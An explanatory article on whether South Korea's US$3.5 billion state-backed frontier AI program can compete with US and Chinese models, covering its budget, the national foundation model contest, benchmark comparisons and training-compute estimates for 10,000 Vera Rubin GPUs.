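# Can US$3.5 billion make Korea's state-backed AI model competitive with US and Chinese frontier AI?

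## What Korea has funded

Under its frontier program, the South Korean government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won of public money, about US$3.5 billion, in a homegrown AI model meant to rank near the best in the world. The Ministry of Science and ICT runs the program. The National Assembly passed its budget on 2 December 2026, and work is due to start in March 2027. The program takes its name from "frontier model", industry slang for a general-purpose AI model that performs at or near the best level available at a given date. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make most frontier models, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are their main challengers.

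Whether $3.5 billion can make Korea's model competitive with US and Chinese frontier AI depends first on what the money buys, which is mostly chips and text.

### From money to model

A language model is a list of numbers called parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Training sets these numbers. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, then a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next prediction. The text is split into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A thousand tokens make roughly 750 English words, and recent large models have each been trained on more than ten trillion tokens.

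All of this is arithmetic, and engineers measure it by counting the steps. One addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total for a training run is the model's training compute, and a standard rule of thumb puts it at six FLOP per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

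Many large models switch on only some of their parameters for any one token, and in that case only the active ones count.

Training a large AI model takes so many calculations that an ordinary processor would need far too long. AI companies use graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were first made to draw video-game images by doing thousands of small calculations at once. Training can be split up in the same way, so companies connect thousands of GPUs in data centers and run them for weeks or months. The American company Nvidia dominates the market for these chips, and Korea wants to buy its Vera Rubin generation.

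After training a model, a developer can keep its parameters (also called weights) on its own servers and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download and run. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model, though Korean officials usually say "open" or "open-source". The term matters here because they hope to match the leading Chinese open models.

### The competition that came first

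Korea already had a state-backed model program, the national foundation model project, or Dokpamo in its Korean abbreviation. It began in 2025 as a knockout contest in which the government gives GPUs to several teams, evaluates their models in rounds and drops the losers. Three teams remain, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage, and the third round will leave two (Jie, 2026, *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*). Nam (2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*) expected the two names by the end of 2026, while 이 (2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*) put the end of the evaluation at around February 2027. Under the original plan, each finalist gets 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027. According to Nam, Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that this offer stands and that each finalist may either join the frontier program or adapt its own model to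 particular industries. He sounded less settled in the transcript of the same briefing published by 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, where he said the ministry would certainly choose two teams but was still considering whether to support them in the same way as before.

One weakness of the contest was that it spread scarce GPUs across several companies in the early rounds, while foreign labs were concentrating theirs. According to the transcript, Ryu thought that handing out GPUs a thousand at a time could not keep a Korean developer close to frontier models.

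### From work plan to vote

The ministry proposed the idea before it had a budget figure. 정 (2026) reported in *3대 메가 프로젝트 총력, 한국형 챗GPT 올해 나온다* that the ministry presented its plans for the second half of the year to President Lee Jae Myung on 16 July 2026. It promised a model in the global top ten by the end of 2026, followed by a concentrated push on GPUs, data and talent to reach the very top tier.

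The cabinet approved the 2027 budget bill on 1 September. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, listed the three budget lines that make up the program but did not give their total. On 8 September, a Yonhap story published in The Korea Herald as *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026) cited officials who put the investment at 4.7 trillion won and said the exact details were still undecided.

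이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026), published the same evening, reported that the money would be an equity investment made through the Future Response Fund, a new state fund. Unlike a grant, which comes with conditions but gives the state no ownership, an equity investment buys a share of the company. If the developer becomes valuable, so does the public's share, and if it fails, the share may be worth nothing.

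Officials have given two reasons for choosing equity. Ryu told reporters that it would let the public share in the returns. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon gave lawmakers a more defensive account on 23 October, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. He said the ministry had first meant to give the frontier work to the two Dokpamo finalists. But the older project offered about 1,000 GPUs per company and the new one would offer 10,000 or more, and the ministry feared being accused of showering public money on chosen firms. So it opened a separate competition and switched from grants to equity. The two reasons are compatible, though Bae's better explains the timing.

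Ryu gave the first full public account of the program in a briefing on 2 October. He said it would be separate from Dokpamo and open to companies that had never taken part in Dokpamo. It would combine state and private money, possibly in a new company set up to hold the investment. He dated the change in official thinking to April 2026, when the American lab Anthropic previewed its model Claude Mythos. He said Korean companies and the government agreed that the global race had entered a different phase.

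The first hostile questions about the program came four days later, when Park Jeong-ha, a lawmaker from the opposition People Power Party, demanded records of who had decided on such a sum, and where. Bae answered that he had proposed the program himself and discussed it with the finance authorities and the president's office, but that some of the talks were still at the idea stage and had no finished minutes.

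Lee then presented the plan to the National Assembly in his budget speech of 2 November. He called a Korean model with world-leading performance a national strategic asset (Stan, 2026, *South Korea will nearly double AI spending to $16B*) and asked lawmakers to pass the budget by the legal deadline. They passed it late on the day of the deadline, 2 December. Of the 251 members present, 181 voted in favor, 34 against and 36 abstained (조, 2026, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*). The frontier program accounts for a little under 0.6% of the 825 trillion won budget.

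That vote funded the program, which still has no developer. The ministry planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and to choose the recipient around February 2027.

### What the 4.7 trillion won is for

The September proposal contained three items. The dollar figures below use 1,350 won to the dollar, close to the rate the Korean press used to convert 4.7 trillion won to $3.48 billion or $3.49 billion. In November, Stan used a rate of about 1,330, which gives $3.53 billion.

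| Item | Won | US dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Vera Rubin class | 3.85 trillion | 2.85 billion | 82.4% |
| About 1 trillion tokens of high-quality training data | 800 billion | 593 million | 17.1% |
| Talent | 25 billion | 19 million | 0.5% |
| Total | 4.675 trillion | 3.46 billion | 100% |

So this is overwhelmingly a purchase of hardware. It works out at 385 million won, or about $285,000, for each GPU.

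The data budget of 800 billion won for a trillion tokens works out to 0.8 won per token, or nearly $600 per million tokens. That is a price for material that someone has to license, write or check by hand. A trillion tokens is less than a tenth of what a recent large model trains on, so most of the text will have to come from elsewhere, presumably the public web and whatever the winning company already holds.

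The 25 billion won budgeted for talent would pay only 100 researchers 250 million won each (about $185,000) for one year, so the companies will have to cover most of the payroll.

Korean sources give the size of the program as either 4.6 or 4.7 trillion won because the total, 4.675 trillion, is 4.6 when truncated and 4.7 when rounded. The briefing reports and 파이낸셜뉴스's *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026) round the GPU line up to 3.9 trillion, and adding 0.8 trillion to that also gives 4.7 trillion, without counting the talent money.

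After parliament's vote, 박 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*, and 연 (2026), in *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조원...AI･첨단과학기술 본격 투자*, both reported 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and talent together. The difference from the earlier figure of 4.7 trillion won is probably not a cut, because Park and Bae were already arguing over a 4.6 trillion won program on 6 October, eight weeks before the vote, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*.

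Any cut the Assembly made to the three lines was under 3%. If the 4.6 trillion won figure was rounded down, the cut was at most 75 billion won. If it was rounded to the nearest 100 billion, the cut was between 25 billion and 125 billion won. Neither December report mentions any change to the program, and the ministry's total budget rose by 81.5 billion won during the review, to 29.729 trillion won.

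The frontier program survived the fight over its source of money, the Future Response Fund, which was the most disputed item in the budget. The two main parties agreed to create the fund but cut its 2027 projects by 14%, from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion, and lowered the limit on how far the government can alter the fund's plans on its own from 30% to 20%. Kim Joon-hyung, floor leader of the smaller Rebuilding Korea Party, complained that the contested projects had gone to a small group of negotiators who kept no transcript. If that is right, outsiders can trace what happened to any single project, including the frontier program, only by comparing the totals before and after the negotiations.

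### The larger totals

News coverage reports the 4.7 trillion won alongside several larger figures, so it is easy to count money meant for other purposes as part of the frontier program's funding.

The nearest figure is 5.5937 trillion won, the ministry's budget heading for top-tier AI models and technology. 강 (2026), in *과기부 내년 예산 29.6조원 역대 최대…AI 예산 9.4조로 84% 급증*, stated that this total includes the GPU, data and talent lines. Without them, 919 billion won remains, which seems to pay for the other research the ministry announced under the same heading: smaller and more efficient models, AI that runs on phones and other devices, autonomous agents and cyber defense tools.

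The ministry's whole AI budget is 9.4 trillion won, 84% more than in 2026. It consists of the 5.5937 trillion above, 1.8611 trillion for AI services, 1.1707 trillion for what the ministry calls an inclusive AI society, and 795.6 billion for its part in three "megaprojects". The frontier program is almost exactly half of the total. The services money includes 250 billion won for a free public chatbot, part of which will be spent on renting about 2,000 Nvidia GPUs of an older type. Those GPUs will run the chatbot and are separate from the 10,000 for the frontier model.

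The largest figure, 21.3 trillion won, covers spending across the whole government on AI and the three megaprojects, which Lee named as semiconductors, AI data centers and physical AI (AI that controls robots and other machines). Much of this money is for things that have little to do with training a language model, including high-voltage substations, water supply for chip factories and new capital for the state power company.

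Sources disagree on whether the 21.3 trillion includes the 4.7 trillion. Stan described the 4.7 trillion as separate, which would bring the total to 26 trillion. 파이낸셜뉴스 listed the GPUs and the data among the things the 21.3 trillion would pay for. It is more likely that the 4.7 trillion is included, since officials cited by Yonhap placed the program within the ministry's own AI budget, and it would be strange for a government-wide AI total to leave out half of the leading ministry's AI money. Either way, the amount for the frontier model is the same.

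### One year's money

The 4.7 trillion won is an appropriation for 2027 only. The published figures include no amount for 2028 or later.

Government support for the model may be less limited to one year than it appears, partly because of the Future Response Fund. KDI's *2026년 하반기 경제성장전략* (2026), an official guide to the government's economic strategy, described the fund as a reserve of surplus tax revenue, largely from the semiconductor boom, that can fund long-term investments steadily, whereas an ordinary budget is spent within the year. The government expected to put 162.3 trillion won into it, so money could be available for a second round if the first went well, though nobody has promised one.

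The other is the hardware. GPUs bought in 2027 will last several years. Assuming they last four, the 3.85 trillion won comes to about 960 billion won a year, or about $710 million. That annual figure is a better comparison for a foreign lab's yearly computing bill than the full $3.5 billion, at least until Korea decides whether to pay again.

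## The goal, and how far Korean models are from it

Whether that money is enough depends on what the Korean model has to match, and the government has changed its answer since 2025.

### How the official goal changed

The national foundation model project started in June 2025 with the goal of reaching at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading frontier models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. It also aimed to produce a model that Korean organizations could train, modify and run without depending on a foreign lab, according to Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

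*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reported that the government acknowledged in 2026 that AI had changed dramatically, above all with the preview of Claude Mythos. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, did not accept this as an excuse and wrote on Facebook that American and Chinese AI had been advancing all along and that Korea had lacked a strategy. He has a point, since a target set as a share of the leading models' performance rises whenever those models improve.

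At the briefing on 2 October, a reporter asked Ryu whether the new program aimed too high, given what American companies spend. Ryu said it would be unrealistic to compete with them on equal terms. But he thought that if the state put in about 5 trillion won and private investors a corresponding amount, Korea could aim for a model nearly as good as China's top open models. He added that such a model would solve a great many problems, and that he was still asking experts how to state a goal the public would find worth the money.

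The Korean wording in 안's transcript puts the model just behind the Chinese leaders. Ryu's estimate also assumes matching private investment. If "corresponding" means won for won, he was describing a program of about 9.4 trillion won ($7 billion), and he did not say what $3.5 billion could do alone.

Officials have promised more elsewhere. The ministry's July plan refers to the very top tier, and the president's budget speech refers to world-leading performance. 헤럴드경제's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026) included the phrase "a challenge for the world's second rank", which could mean second place or the group below the leaders. Even Ryu, as Nam quoted him, described the choice as between a mid-tier model and one that can compete with the world's leading models. Anyone who takes the president's phrase as the goal will consider the program a failure even if it delivers exactly what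 Ryu described.

Bae's reasons for the program also don't quite fit Ryu's goal. According to Lee, Bae told lawmakers that Korea needed frontier AI to respond to cybersecurity threats and to solve problems that earlier systems could not. Those are reasons to want the strongest model available, and a model one step behind China's would not be the strongest. Bae also said the older project should bring its models closer to the open-weight models in use worldwide. The best of those are Chinese, so the two programs now have nearly the same target.

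### Three yardsticks

Ryu gave no figure for "nearly as good", so measuring the gap requires benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines nine benchmarks into its Intelligence Index, which covers office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The science ministry used the index in its own contest. The index's main weakness is that the firm keeps changing the tests. On 4 September Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, because leading models had nearly mastered it. It added more realistic office tasks and gave more weight to tests with secret answers, which are harder to game. Version 4.3 then added Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model completes programming jobs by typing commands into a computer. By November the index had reached version 5.0.1.

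Scores from different versions cannot be compared. LG's first contest model, K-EXAONE, scored 32 in January 2026, according to The Korea Times (2026), but 22 on version 4.1.1, which was in use in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE*. Its successor, K-EXAONE 2.0, scored 31 on the same version. LG therefore gained nine points, although comparing the new model's 31 with January's 32 would suggest a one-point drop.

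The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is meant to avoid this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, explains the method. It fits results from many benchmarks onto a single scale, even though no model has attempted most of them. A rise from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as one from 100 to 110. The scale's starting point is arbitrary, and Epoch AI warns that only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Artificial Analysis has a similar long-run scale, the Progress Index.

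Some people find a lag in time easier to grasp than a gap in points. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each major open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed.

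The measured lag in days also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, a post comparing results on 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions are secret. The longer lag is probably more accurate, because developers can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or by accident. Raschka also pointed out that labs may reach a score privately well before they release the model.

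### What 95 percent can mean

Upstage's Solar Pro 4 answers 89% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly, according to Opper's *Solar Pro 4*, a page that republishes Artificial Analysis data. No model can score above 100%, so Solar Pro 4 has at least 89% of the score of any model in the world. If the best model gets 94%, the ratio is

89 ÷ 94 = 94.7%,

and Upstage has practically met the 2025 target.

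On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the same model scores 0%. The leaders are Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with 66.4, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 65.7, according to 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. Opper's *K-EXAONE 2.0* reports a similar pattern for LG's model, which scores 83% on GPQA Diamond and 0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A Korean model can therefore be most of the way to the frontier on one test and far from it on another.

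The reason is that an easy test squeezes good models together near the top. Item response theory, the statistical method behind the Progress Index, makes this easy to see. In its simplest form, a model's expected score depends only on its ability minus the difficulty of the test:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

Suppose model A has an ability of 5 and model B an ability of 3. These numbers are invented.

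| Test | Model A | Model B | B as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (difficulty 0) | 99.3% | 95.3% | 96% |
| Hard (difficulty 5) | 50.0% | 11.9% | 24% |

B passes the 95% target on the easy test and misses it by a mile on the hard one, though neither model has changed.

Percentages work no better on Epoch's scale, because they depend on where the scale starts. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, a record score of 174. A model with 95% of that would score 165.3, almost nine points less. If Epoch had chosen a starting point that made every score 100 points lower, Fable would have 74, and the 95% threshold would be less than four points below it, less than half the original gap.

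Even on a single index, the percentage can change quickly. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Kimi therefore had 95% of the best score, and Ryu's goal and the 2025 goal were briefly the same. Then Anthropic released Fable 5.2. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that by 4 December Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points. That leaves it with a little over 80% of the best score.

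### Where the models stand

The Intelligence Index is still the best way to compare the Korean models with their rivals, as long as the scores come from the same version of the index.

| Model | Developer | Version 4.1.1, August 2026 | Version 5.0.1, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | not yet released | 65 (November) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | not yet released | 53 to 54 (4 December) |
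| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 60 | – |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 47 | – |
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage | 42 | 14 (22 November) |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 37 | – |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 35 | 9 (23 November) |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 31 | 7.6 (late 2026) |

The Fable 5.2 score comes from Artificial Analysis's November page on the model, and the Kimi K3.1 Pro score is that number minus the gap EconoTimes reported. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026) and Money Today (2026) published the Korean scores for August. The later Korean scores come from Artificial Analysis's *Solar Pro 4* and *A.X-K2*, and from Opper. Upstage has two entries because it entered the open-weight Solar Open 2 in the government's contest and sells the stronger Solar Pro 4 as a closed product.

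On the current version, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 40 points ahead of Solar Pro 4, the best model from the three teams still in the contest. Kimi trails Fable 5.2 by less than a third of that. Most of the gap between Korea and the American frontier is therefore between Korea and China, which makes Ryu's goal less modest than it sounds next to parity with the Americans.

The Korean scores fell steeply between August and November because the tests changed. Older versions of the index gave more weight to exam questions, which these models handle well. The newer tests focus more on agentic work, meaning long jobs in which a model plans steps and operates software by itself. K-EXAONE 2.0 scores 4% on a test of automating office software and 1% on a hard coding test. The change applied to every developer, but it lowered the Korean models' scores more than most. SK Telecom's A.X K2 scores 9 on the index,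 while the median for large open-weight models is 23.

Solar Pro 4 is also slow. It takes about 65 minutes for an average task on the index, compared with a median of under seven minutes for models at a similar price.

The August scores looked much better, and on 26 August Artificial Analysis called Korea a clear third in the global AI race, Edaily reported. Motif 3 and Solar Pro 4 had the highest scores of any models from outside the United States and China. But Korea was still a distant third. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a low-priced Chinese model, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, five points above Motif 3 and 10 above Solar Pro 4. Upstage charged more than twice as much for Solar Pro 4 as DeepSeek did for the text users send in, and more than four times as much for the text the model writes.

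Korean developers are improving, though. SK Telecom reported that A.X K2 beat its predecessor by an average of 32.2 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. LG's nine-point gain took about seven months. Kimi K3 was 29 points ahead of K-EXAONE 2.0 in August, so at the same pace LG would need close to two years to reach Kimi K3's August level. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, argued that the nine-point gain understates LG's progress. *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026) reports his explanation that LG had to make its model much larger before it could compete at the frontier, and that the modest gain was part of testing the technology at that scale. He may be right, but Motif 3 beat LG's model by 16 points with less than half as many parameters.

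### The government's own evaluations

The ministry has judged the same developers twice, and its second ranking looks quite different from the one above.

Fifteen consortia applied to the national foundation model project in 2025, according to Kan and colleagues. Ten passed a document review, and in August the government picked five: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. Nam lists the internet company Kakao among the prominent developers that failed to meet the criteria. Since Kakao was not one of the five, it must have been eliminated during this selection, before the first evaluation.

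In the first evaluation, in January 2026, benchmarks counted for 40 marks out of 100, expert review for 35 and user testing for 25. LG scored highest on the benchmarks, with 33.6 of the 40 marks. The company said its K-EXAONE model came first in 10 of the 13 tests, with an average score of 72. The model also ranked seventh in the world among open-weight models on the Intelligence Index, and was the only one in the top 10 from outside the United States and China.

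NC AI finished last and was eliminated as planned. The government then also disqualified Naver because it had built its model with vision and audio encoders from Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. An encoder is a separate network that turns pictures or sound into a form a language model can process. Naver said it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time, but the government refused to let it back in.

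Kan and colleagues have some sympathy for Naver, because the government had not been clear about what teams could take from open-source models. It settled on a rule only after the teams had submitted their work. They could copy a foreign design, but they had to train every component themselves from scratch. If the frontier program keeps this rule, its developer cannot start from Kimi's published weights, which would be the quickest way to come close to Kimi.

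Because two teams were gone instead of one, the ministry held an extra contest and gave the empty place to Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 employees. Motif then produced the best Korean model of the year. Kan and colleagues estimated that all the computing for the model, including experiments, cost only about $15 million.

The second evaluation, in August, kept the split of 40, 35 and 25 marks. This time, 25 of the 40 benchmark marks came from the Intelligence Index and 15 from tests by the National Information Society Agency, a public body. Of the 25 user marks, 15 came from experienced AI users and 10 from the general public. The ministry announced the three remaining teams on 18 August without the full scores, which it released on 27 August after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) lists them.

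| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif ranked first on benchmarks but last on every other part of the evaluation. It scored 4.0 marks more than LG, the team it needed to beat, on benchmarks, but 2.4 fewer with the experts and 4.8 fewer with the users. If only benchmarks had counted, LG would have been eliminated. The conversion into marks also hurt Motif, because a 16-point lead on the Intelligence Index was worth only about four marks out of 100.

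Ryu acknowledged Motif's benchmark results but said the model had scored lower than the others on usability, which carried a lot of weight (정, 2026, *독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*). The ministry said it had worked out the criteria with the teams over several meetings, and that none of them objected when it sent them the final version.

Kan and colleagues were shocked by the result. They complained that outsiders didn't know which tasks the users had tried or how they had judged the answers, and that users knew whose model they were testing, which may have favored the famous companies. The expert panel graded criteria such as "development strategy" and "ecosystem impact", where a conglomerate has an advantage over a small startup. They had also heard that some reviewers worried about Motif's technology leaving the country through its foreign investors, which is a strange worry because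 the contest requires teams to publish their technology.

The ministry's side has a respectable case. A developer can train a model to do well on particular benchmarks without making it much more useful, and a ministry official told 서 that the evaluators were watching for that. If Motif had done this, its score should have dropped further than its rivals' when Artificial Analysis replaced some of the tests. Opper's *Motif 3* lists the model at 33.6 on what it calls the previous version of the index, and Opper's page for Solar Pro 4 lists 28.2 under the same label. If both pages refer to the same version, each model lost about 14 points, which is weak evidence in Motif's favor.

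Bae himself said in August that the evaluation system lagged behind global standards. The frontier program, which Motif can still apply to, will need a better system because the program will choose who receives far more money.

### The leaders in 2027 and 2028

A model from the frontier program will compete with whatever the American and Chinese labs have released by the time it is ready. The program starts in March 2027, and the developer then has to get its chips running, train a model and test it. At a guess, December 2027 would be early for a first result, and June 2028 would be more comfortable.

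Epoch AI's index allows a rough projection. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The starting point is Fable 5.2's 174 in November 2026, and December 2027 is 13 months later:

174 + 14 × 13/12 = 189.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by eight points on average, according to Epoch AI. Subtracting eight from the closed frontier's score gives a rough score for the Chinese models that Ryu wants to approach.

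| | November 2026 | December 2027 | June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best US model | 174 | 189 | 196 |
| Best Chinese open-weight model | 166 | 181 | 188 |

To match China's best open model in December 2027, the Korean model would need to be seven points better than Fable 5.2, today's strongest American model, which would put it half a year ahead. To be "nearly as good", it could fall a few points short of that, but it would probably still have to match Fable 5.2.

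The projection assumes that progress continues at the average pace of the past two years and that the eight-point gap stays the same. That pace may be too low, because Epoch also found that open-weight models were four months behind on average, and eight points in four months is 24 points a year. At that speed, the best US model would reach 200 by December 2027 and the best Chinese open model would reach 192, which is 18 points above Fable 5.2.

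The gap could also change. American labs accuse Chinese developers of relying on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, and have tightened their defenses against it. If this slows the Chinese labs, Korea's target will move more slowly. 佘 doubts the defenses will have that effect, because Moonshot improved Kimi after American labs tightened them.

Chinese labs might also stop publishing the weights of their best models, a risk Kan and colleagues raise for open models in general. The best open model would then stop improving while China's best closed models kept improving. Ryu mentioned both China's open models and its top models in the same sentence, so he would then have to say which he meant.

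## How much computing the budget buys

Most of Korea's budget will go on 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, at 385 million won (about $285,000) each. That is a lot for one GPU, so we first need to establish what counts as a "unit" and what else the price covers.

### What 385 million won pays for

Nvidia publishes specifications for a single Rubin GPU, for a "superchip" that joins two of them to an ordinary processor called Vera, and for the NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. If a Korean unit were a superchip, the program would get 20,000 GPUs, and each would cost half as much as if a unit were a single GPU.

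A unit is almost certainly one GPU. 최 (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*, gave Vera Rubin's speed as 35 quadrillion calculations per second. That is Nvidia's figure for a single GPU, whereas a superchip does 70 quadrillion.

The ministry's 2026 purchase also suggests that a Vera Rubin unit is a single GPU rather than a superchip. The ministry bought 2,016 Vera Rubin units and 7,688 B300s, which it counted as equal to about 19,000 B200s in total, according to Digital Today. The B200 and the newer B300 belong to Blackwell, the generation before Rubin. Hashrate Index puts a Rubin GPU at 3.5 times the training speed of a Blackwell one, so 2,016 Rubin GPUs would equal about 7,000 B200s. The B300s would then account for the other 12,000, or about 1.6 B200s each, which is plausible. If the units were superchips, each B300 would have to be slower than a B200.

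Korea has budgeted $285,000 per GPU, far more than the big cloud companies pay. Tom's Hardware reported a Morgan Stanley estimate that a Vera Rubin rack costs them about $7.8 million, including $55,000 for each GPU. PC Gamer advised slight caution because this is an outside estimate. 3DTested's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*, which draws on the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, reports rack prices of up to $8.8 million.

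Korea is a much smaller customer and may pay more. Morgan Stanley put the previous rack, the GB300 NVL72, at about $4 million, but Wing's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* cites reported prices of $6 million to $6.5 million. The third row below applies the same markup to the Vera Rubin estimate.

| Basis | Per rack | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley estimate for large cloud companies | $7.8 million | $108,000 |
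| Upper price from DigiTimes | $8.8 million | $122,000 |
| Morgan Stanley estimate plus the GB300 markup | $11.7–12.7 million | $163,000–176,000 |
| Korean budget | $20.5 million | $285,000 |

Even in the third row, more than $100,000 per GPU is left over, probably because the budget covers much more than racks. In July, before the purchase became part of the frontier program, the ministry was discussing about 4 trillion won for the same 10,000 GPUs. 최 (2026), in *[단독] 정부, GPU 확보전 내년 '베라 루빈' 1만장 올인*, explained that under that scheme, cloud companies use the state's money to buy the GPUs, install them and run them as a service. The price must therefore include the servers and the network, along with at least some of the operating costs. Korean reports on the budget don't break it down, so outsiders can't tell how many years of electricity and floor space it includes, if any.

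The ministry's own record suggests that it simply carried its 2026 price forward. In 2025 it spent 1.5 trillion won on 13,000 GPUs, or 115 million won each. In 2026 it spent 2.08 trillion won on 9,704, or 214 million won each. The chips were getting faster, though, and the price of computing itself has hardly moved:

2026: 2.08 trillion won ÷ 19,000 B200 equivalents = 109 million won

2027: 3.85 trillion won ÷ 35,000 B200 equivalents = 110 million won

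A new generation of chips normally makes computing cheaper, but the ministry faced higher costs in 2026, which it blamed on more expensive memory and storage. Memory makes up about a quarter of the price of a Vera Rubin rack. Some of that money will return to Korea, since Samsung and SK Hynix make this memory.

The 2026 scheme also let the cloud companies keep 3,328 of the 9,704 GPUs, a little over a third, for their own commercial services. If the frontier program allowed the same, its developer would get about 6,600 GPUs instead of 10,000. An equity investment may work differently, and the terms should make that explicit.

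### From chips to training compute

The sum itself is short:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds.

Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. With 16 bits per number, in the format called BF16, a Rubin GPU can do 4 quadrillion operations per second. With 8 bits (FP8) it can do 17.5 quadrillion, and with 4 bits (NVFP4, Nvidia's own format) it can do 35 quadrillion. Fewer bits mean more rounding errors, which can spoil a long training run. I​n practice FP8 is a sensible middle choice, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek showed in 2024 that a large model could train mostly in FP8. Ten thousand GPUs then have a peak speed of

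10,000 × 1.75 × 10¹⁶ = 1.75 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

No training run gets near the peak speed of its GPUs. GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data from other GPUs, and when one breaks, the whole run may have to go back to its last saved state. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, using 16-bit numbers. Lower precision speeds up the arithmetic but doesn't shorten the waiting, so utilisation tends to fall. A team new to clusters of this size should probably plan on 30%, and 40% would be a good result.

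The developer chooses how long to train. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and argued that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. Chips and methods improve during a long run, so a developer that starts later can overtake one that is still training. The table covers runs of 60 to 180 days.

| Utilisation | 60 days | 120 days | 180 days |
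|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 30% | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 5.4 × 10²⁶ | 8.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

The middle case is 10,000 GPUs at 30% utilisation for 120 days:

1.75 × 10²⁰ × 0.30 × 10,368,000 seconds = 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This is a very large amount of computing by Korean standards. The cluster would take about 32 hours to train the model in the earlier example, which has 100 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens. Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens would take 66 days.

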